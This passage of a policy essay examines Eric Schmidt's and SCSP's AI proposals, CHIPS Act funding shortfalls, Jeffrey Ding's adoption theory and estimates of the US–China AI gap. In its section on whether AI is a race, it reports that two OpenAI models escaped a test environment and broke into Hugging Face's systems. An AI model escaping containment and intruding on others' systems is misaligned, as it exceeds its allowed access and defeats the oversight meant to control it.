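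SCSP's tone on risk also changed. In 2023, one of its two objectives was for the United States and its allies to avoid a destabilising AI arms race through dialogue and shared rules. In 2024, it still wanted international rules but argued that discussion of AGI should not focus mainly on the risks and that constantly studying the dangers of escalation was counterproductive.

The 2024 strategy also contains a good argument against putting AGI first. SCSP lists technologies in which America has lost ground, including 5G, electric vehicle batteries, hypersonic missiles and commercial drones. It attributes most of these losses to a lack of resources, organisation and policy, "not … a lack of imagination or invention". If that is right, inventing AGI would not by itself solve the problem. SCSP partly accepts this, as it says AGI alone will not be enough and asks for national programmes in other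 technologies.

### The CHIPS and Science Act

Schmidt's essay presents the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 as $200 billion of funding, but Congress had only authorised most of that money. Authorisation allows a programme to receive up to a certain amount, but an agency can spend the money only after Congress appropriates it, usually in a separate law each year. The act itself appropriated about $52.7 billion for the semiconductor industry, mostly as subsidies for factories. Later Congresses were free to ignore the much larger authorisations for science.

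The National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the basic research at American universities, shows how much difference this makes:

| Budget year | Authorised for the NSF | Appropriated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $15.6 billion | $9.1 billion | 58% |
| 2026 | $17.8 billion | $8.8 billion | 49% |

In its 2023 memo, SCSP asked Congress to appropriate all the science funding it had authorised for 2024, and put the shortfall at around $5 billion for the NSF and two other science agencies. The NSF alone ended up $6.5 billion short.

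### What became of the proposals

| Proposal | What followed | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology Competitiveness Council and analysis office | Members of Congress introduced bills in 2022 and 2023. SCSP was still asking for both bodies in May 2024 | The bills have expired |
| More partnerships at the national laboratories | In November 2025, President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to build an AI research platform with the laboratories and private companies, the "Genesis Mission" | Under way |
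| Federal R&D at 1% of GDP by 2026 | The share was 0.73% in 2022. In 2024 SCSP moved the deadline to 2030 | Well short of 1% |
| Tighter export controls, from the commission's 2021 report | The Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022 | Schmidt said in May that the limits on AI chips had begun to fail, as IT之家 reported |

The Genesis Mission closely resembles a scientific discovery platform that SCSP had proposed for one of the laboratories. Many others also wanted to use the laboratories for AI, so the resemblance doesn't prove that SCSP inspired it. The evidence of influence is stronger for export controls. Transformer reports that the commission's work shaped both the policy and the choice of people who carried it out, including Jason Matheny, who went from the commission to the White House science office.

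The two proposals that made the most progress needed only a president's decision. Raising R&D from 0.73% to 1% of GDP, a 37% increase in its share of the economy, would have required Congress to approve the money every year. The US government has therefore done more to restrict China's access to chips than to pay for the research that SCSP considers the source of innovation power.

### Schmidt's investments and the idea of a race

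Schmidt's critics object that he advised the government on AI while he had a large financial stake in it. In 2019, when he led the Defense Innovation Board and the commission, he owned shares worth over $5.3 billion in Alphabet, Google's parent company, according to his Apple TV biography. CNBC reported in October 2022 that he and entities connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he chaired the commission. It found no sign that he had broken any ethics rules, and his spokesman said he had complied with them all. Congress had intended the commission to draw on industry, and executives from Oracle, Amazon and Microsoft also served on it.

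Complying with the rules does not remove the conflict of interest. The commission asked the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI and to work more closely with commercial suppliers, which would expand the market for companies like those its chairman owned. According to Transformer, the Pentagon's AI budget request only slightly more than doubled, from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

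Transformer makes the broader accusation that technology companies promoted the idea of an AI race with China because it helped them win contracts and avoid regulation. It includes Schmidt and SCSP, along with the research organisations CSET and RAND, in a group of leaders, investors and foundations that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking. The article discloses that Transformer's main funder is a foundation that also funded CSET and RAND.

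SCSP's publications answer some of this criticism. In its 2023 memo, SCSP said it wanted to avoid an arms race and worried that industry would leave universities and the government behind. It asked for public money to give academic and non-profit researchers access to computing power, which someone who only wanted to enrich AI companies would have had little reason to do.

Schmidt's investments don't show whether his proposals are good. If federal research spending is too low, it would be too low even if he owned nothing. A financial interest in AI also doesn't lead to one particular policy. Nvidia, which sells AI chips, calls export controls misguided, while the AI company Anthropic wants them tightened, and both say their preferred policy would help America win.

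An adviser's conflict of interest matters more when officials have to take the adviser's word. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had started a "Manhattan Project" for AGI and that his company needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Schmidt's statements about AGI and Chinese progress need the same kind of checking because they are harder to verify than claims about government research spending, which anyone can look up.

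## The US–China contest in AI: invention against adoption

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks leadership goes to the country that spreads a general purpose technology most widely, whoever invented it. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, which Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025) summarises, draws on the histories of Britain, Germany, the United States and Japan. If Ding is right, the country whose ordinary factories, hospitals and offices use AI the most is likely to lead.

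### Ding's evidence

Ding argues that Britain led the first industrial revolution because it put iron machinery to work across many trades. Germany later had the stronger chemical industry, but the United States overtook Britain, which Ding attributes to the spread of machines through American manufacturing. By 1907 America's machine intensity, a measure of how heavily industry relied on machinery, was more than double Britain's. Some of the causation may run the other way, since manufacturers in a rich country with high wages have the money and the motive to buy machines. These precedents may also be an imperfect guide to AI, because none of the older technologies could do research.

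In *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies*, testimony to a US congressional commission, Ding (2023) applied the theory to China. He separated the indicators of innovation in the 2020 Global Innovation Index, such as companies' research spending, from the indicators of diffusion, such as links between businesses and universities. China nearly matched the United States on innovation but was far behind on diffusion. It had done very well with mobile payments and high-speed rail, but its businesses had been slow to adopt cloud computing, industrial robots and factory software.

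For AI, Ding counted the universities that employed at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference. In 2020–21 China had 29 and the United States had 159. The count is an indirect measure of adoption, since it relies on the plausible assumption that these universities train the engineers who take AI into ordinary companies. Ding used it to criticise a 2020 report by Graham Allison and Schmidt, which he thought had exaggerated China's ability to spread AI on the basis of its many computer science graduates.

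### What Ding and Schmidt still disagree about

Schmidt can reply that his definition of innovation power already includes adoption, but he and Ding still disagree about priorities. Ding complains that Washington's usual answer for any strategic technology is to spend more on research and development, which was also SCSP's largest request. He would put more into community colleges, applied technology centres and services that help small businesses adopt AI. Even here the two don't differ much, as Ding cites the final report of Schmidt's own commission to support training more AI workers.

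They differ more about time. Ding's theory is about economic growth, usually over decades, and he says it applies less to military power, prestige and control of supply chains. Schmidt's claim about AGI is that a lead could quickly become decisive. "Even small differences, like a few months, can get amplified," he said at Harvard in November 2024 (The Harvard Crimson, 2024). Ding's history is the better guide unless AI speeds up its own development so strongly that one country could win before diffusion had time to matter.

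### Schmidt's views since 2025

*Superintelligence Strategy*, the March 2025 paper in which Schmidt, Hendrycks and Wang opposed a Manhattan Project for AGI, proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, Fortune reported. A state that tried to race ahead to AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, with cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres, and that fear should deter it. The idea still assumes that a lead could be decisive, because otherwise nobody would risk a war to prevent one. In June, Schmidt described a hypothetical rival only about six months behind the United States and warned that the race could become dangerous, according to Fortune.

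Deterrence also requires each side to know roughly what the other has. At SCSP's AI+ Expo in May 2026, the moderator pointed out that nobody can count AI systems by satellite the way the superpowers once counted missiles, and asked what this meant for stability. Schmidt's answer, in the transcript *Dr. Eric Schmidt*, was mostly about the need for military training data.

Over the same period he paid more attention to adoption. In July 2025 he discussed AI at a conference in Shanghai where, according to China Daily's *In the AI age, what will shape the future* (2025), business leaders called for more international cooperation. In August he and Selina Xu warned against a fixation on AGI in the New York Times. By December, Schmidt thought the greatest risk for America was "winning the AI frontier and still losing the AI era". He wanted American companies to train their workers and make powerful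 models available to smaller businesses, and the country to regain its lead in open-source AI. Ding had made similar recommendations in 2023, but he thought America was ahead in diffusion, while Schmidt feared it was behind.

His forecasts about China have been less steady. In December 2025 he warned that a shortage of funding might leave China behind, Chang reported in *Schmidt says China's AI ascent is losing lift as capital thins*. Five months later, at the SCSP event, he said China had come within six months of the United States, though a year earlier he had thought it one to two years behind. He added that in his world six months amounts to nanoseconds, IT之家 reported. But his 2024 argument implies that even a few months might be decisive. How much a six-month gap matters depends on how strongly AI speeds up AI research, and Schmidt has not settled on an answer.

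In October 2026 he repeated the estimate of about six months at a conference in San Francisco. According to China Daily's *谷歌前CEO：中美AI差距仅6个月 未来全球多数国家或用中国模型* (2026), he said that the contest was not zero-sum, that China was not America's enemy, and that most countries would end up using Chinese models. China Daily is a state newspaper with an interest in publicizing those remarks, but they fit what he had been saying elsewhere about cheap Chinese models.

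### Who has adopted more AI

Schmidt's evidence that China is ahead in adoption is an Edelman poll, in which 60% of Chinese employees used AI at least weekly, compared with 37% of American workers. Ding's figures point the other way:

| Indicator | Data from | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average world rank, innovation indicators | 2020 | 13.8 | 11.9 |
| Average world rank, diffusion indicators | 2020 | 47.2 | 26.9 |
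| World rank for access to and use of information technology | 2017 | 83rd | 16th |
| Universities with a researcher published at a leading AI conference | 2020–21 | 29 | 159 |
| Employees who use AI at least weekly | 2025 | 60% | 37% |

All of Ding's data predate ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022. The obstacles to adoption may also matter less now. A factory needs capital and engineers to install robots, but an office worker can start using a chatbot in a minute. The poll is therefore better evidence than Ding's data of who uses AI today.

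A count of users shows little about how much they get out of AI. Someone who asks a chatbot to polish one email a week counts the same as a programmer who directs ten AI agents all day. China's AI+ initiative aims for 90% integration across key sectors by 2030, with an emphasis on manufacturing, but that target doesn't show how widely AI is used now. Showing that China is winning in Ding's sense would require evidence that Chinese companies have reorganised their work around AI and become more productive. That would be a change from the pattern Kennedy found, in which China's technological progress had done little for its productivity.

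China's advantage is clearer in foreign markets. Its companies give away open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. At a Harvard forum, Ylli Bajraktari, SCSP's chief executive, compared this to China's strategy with 5G, drones and solar panels, which was to take a technology, build it at home, scale it up and sell it cheaply around the world, as reported in The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). For many poorer countries, free models may be the only way to get modern AI, according to a Ukrainian summary of another Schmidt interview, InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект змінить усе* (2026).

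But a downloaded model gives its maker less leverage than a telephone network does. Beijing can't switch off a copy that runs on someone else's computers. It could withhold new versions, which would hurt users more as the old ones aged, but they could then switch to another model. Schmidt's complaint that Chinese open models are mostly outside anyone's control applies to China's control too.

### How large is the frontier gap?

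The frontier gap is how far behind the best American models the best Chinese ones are, measured in time. At the same Harvard forum, Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, put it at about six months. Bajraktari agreed that America was ahead but called the race increasingly "neck and neck". President Trump was far more confident of America's lead in a clip played on Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026).

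| Speaker | Date | Estimate | Basis given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt | May 2026 | Within six months | "Current analysis", unnamed |
| Trump | By June 2026 | US leading "by a lot" | None |
| Sullivan | October 2026 | About six months | His judgement of the net effect, with chips as the main US advantage |
| Bajraktari | October 2026 | US ahead, increasingly "neck and neck" | His judgement |

These are informed opinions, but they may not be independent, because people in this small field read the same analyses. The narrowing of the gap is even less certain than the gap itself, because the evidence for it is largely Schmidt's memory of what he thought a year earlier.

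A more rigorous method is to take the best Chinese model's scores on a set of tests and find when an American model first reached them. But developers can tune a model to do well on popular tests, and the lag may be short in mathematics but long in running a business. The method also covers only models that outsiders can test, and the leading American laboratories have stronger models they have not released. If Chinese laboratories hold back less, the true gap is larger than the public one.

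### Chips and export controls

Sullivan attributes the American lead mainly to advanced chips. China makes only about 4% as many as Nvidia, he said, but smuggling and remote access (renting computers in other countries) bring its effective share closer to 40%. If both percentages use Nvidia's output as the base, China gets about nine-tenths of its compute from chips it did not make:

(40 − 4) ÷ 40 = 90%.

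Schmidt, who lobbied both the Trump and Biden administrations for the controls, gives a different reason for their declining effect. He said in May that Chinese engineers were building systems close to the top American models on much weaker hardware, including Huawei's Ascend chips, and using clever software to get around the delays.

If Sullivan is right, most of China's compute depends on gaps in enforcement, which the United States could try to close. If Schmidt is right, better enforcement would achieve less, and the controls have given Chinese engineers a reason to learn to do without American chips, much as the blacklist pushed Huawei to build its own operating system. Both are probably happening, but Sullivan's rough figures suggest that foreign chips still matter far more to China than its own.

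Some analysts think compute is the better measure of the contest; one Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode is titled *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models. It's About Compute*. A country with more chips can train larger models, run more experiments and serve more users, so compute supports both invention and adoption. Sullivan estimates that Nvidia's output is still two and a half times what China can use. Schmidt also thinks capital markets give the United States a great advantage, because few other countries could raise the money for the largest data centres.

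### Has the flywheel widened the lead?

AI now does a growing share of AI research. Schmidt said in May that a programmer now sets goals for about ten AI agents in the morning, checks their work after lunch and leaves them longer tasks overnight. He dated this big change to around October 2025. Schmidt says the American lead has shrunk since then, although it should have grown if SCSP's innovation flywheel favours the leader.

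This is awkward for the thesis, but it doesn't refute it, because a gap in months is different from a gap in capability. Suppose capability grows by a factor of g each year and the follower is t years behind. The leader is then g^t times as capable. With one doubling a year and a gap of 18 months, that comes to

2^1.5 ≈ 2.8.

With three doublings a year and a gap of six months, it is

8^0.5 ≈ 2.8.

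If the leader's lead in time shrinks to a third of what it was while progress becomes three times as fast, the leader is as far ahead in capability as before. If progress has sped up by less than that, the leader has lost ground in both time and capability. These numbers are invented, and nobody has a natural unit for AI capability, but anyone who infers from a shorter gap that the flywheel has failed needs to say how fast the frontier was moving.

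The gap in months still matters because it is how long the leader has a capability to itself. A laboratory that finds a way to break into foreign computer networks has half a year, instead of a year and a half, to use it before its rivals can do the same.

There are several possible reasons why China has kept up:

- **Distillation.** This means training a model on a stronger model's answers, which Chinese developers do, according to InternetUA's summary of Schmidt's interview. It works only on models that outsiders can query, so it brings a follower close to what the leader has released and not to what the leader has kept back.
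- **Chinese research.** DeepSeek found that a model can be ten times more efficient if it processes information as images of text instead of as words, Fortune (2025) reported. A company can't learn that, or how to run a large model on Ascend chips, by copying a rival's answers.
- **Open-weight releases.** Chinese companies can build on one another's models without starting again. So can everyone else, which is why this explains the number of strong Chinese developers better than it explains their progress against America. OpenAI released two open-weight models of its own in August 2025, after DeepSeek's success.
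- **Foreign chips.** On Sullivan's figures, smuggling and remote access have given China about ten times the compute it could have had from its own factories.

Distillation and foreign chips probably did the most to narrow the gap, because both give a follower quick access to something the leader paid for. Chinese researchers then got more out of their limited compute. The flywheel may well be turning in America, but much of what it produces is leaking abroad, and Chinese programmers can use AI agents too.

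American companies could slow the leak by keeping their best models to themselves, but they would lose the sales that Forethought mentioned and give other countries more reason to choose Chinese models. Protecting the lead in invention this way would reduce America's lead in adoption, which is the opposite of what Ding recommends.

### Is it a race?

Colin Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, argues that the contest has no single finish line. Schmidt similarly described several overlapping contests in December 2025. Sebastian Mallaby says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the "Singularity Delusion"* (2026) that the race may depend on which country puts AI to work across its economy. If they are right, a country that falls six months behind loses some sales and military advantage but can catch up later. Only a self-reinforcing lead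 in AGI would let one country win for good.

The law professors Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson object more fundamentally that this is not a race worth running. The main worry is safety. Sullivan, who wants America to stay ahead, said that perhaps the most important race of all was to avoid a "race to the bottom", in which each side neglects precautions for fear of the other. In July 2026, as Mallaby recounts in the podcast episode on compute, OpenAI admitted that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Hugging Face, also an American company, used a Chinese model to work out what had happened, so the incident is hard to describe as a race between two countries.

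The case for competing is strongest when it comes with cooperation. Gina Raimondo (2026), who oversaw the chip controls as Biden's commerce secretary, argues in *Why the U.S. Must Simultaneously Compete—and Cooperate—With China on AI* that America should outcompete China on the technology while the two countries work together on its risks. Sullivan doesn't think China is ready for an agreement to pace frontier AI development. Schmidt compares such agreements to OPEC, the oil producers' cartel, because a member that has secretly built something better will be tempted to break the deal. On this view, a lead gives America time to be careful and something to bargain with, and it would soon lose both if it simply stopped.

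That argument works only if the leader uses some of its lead for safety. Schmidt says a frontier model takes about six months to build and two to test, according to InternetUA. If every American laboratory doubled its testing time, the country would give up two months of a six-month lead. If only one did, it could immediately fall behind its American competitors, and Schmidt considers the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI fiercer than the old rivalry between the Mac and the PC. Much of the pressure to hurry therefore comes from inside the United States. The government could set the same minimum testing time for every company there without waiting for an agreement with China.
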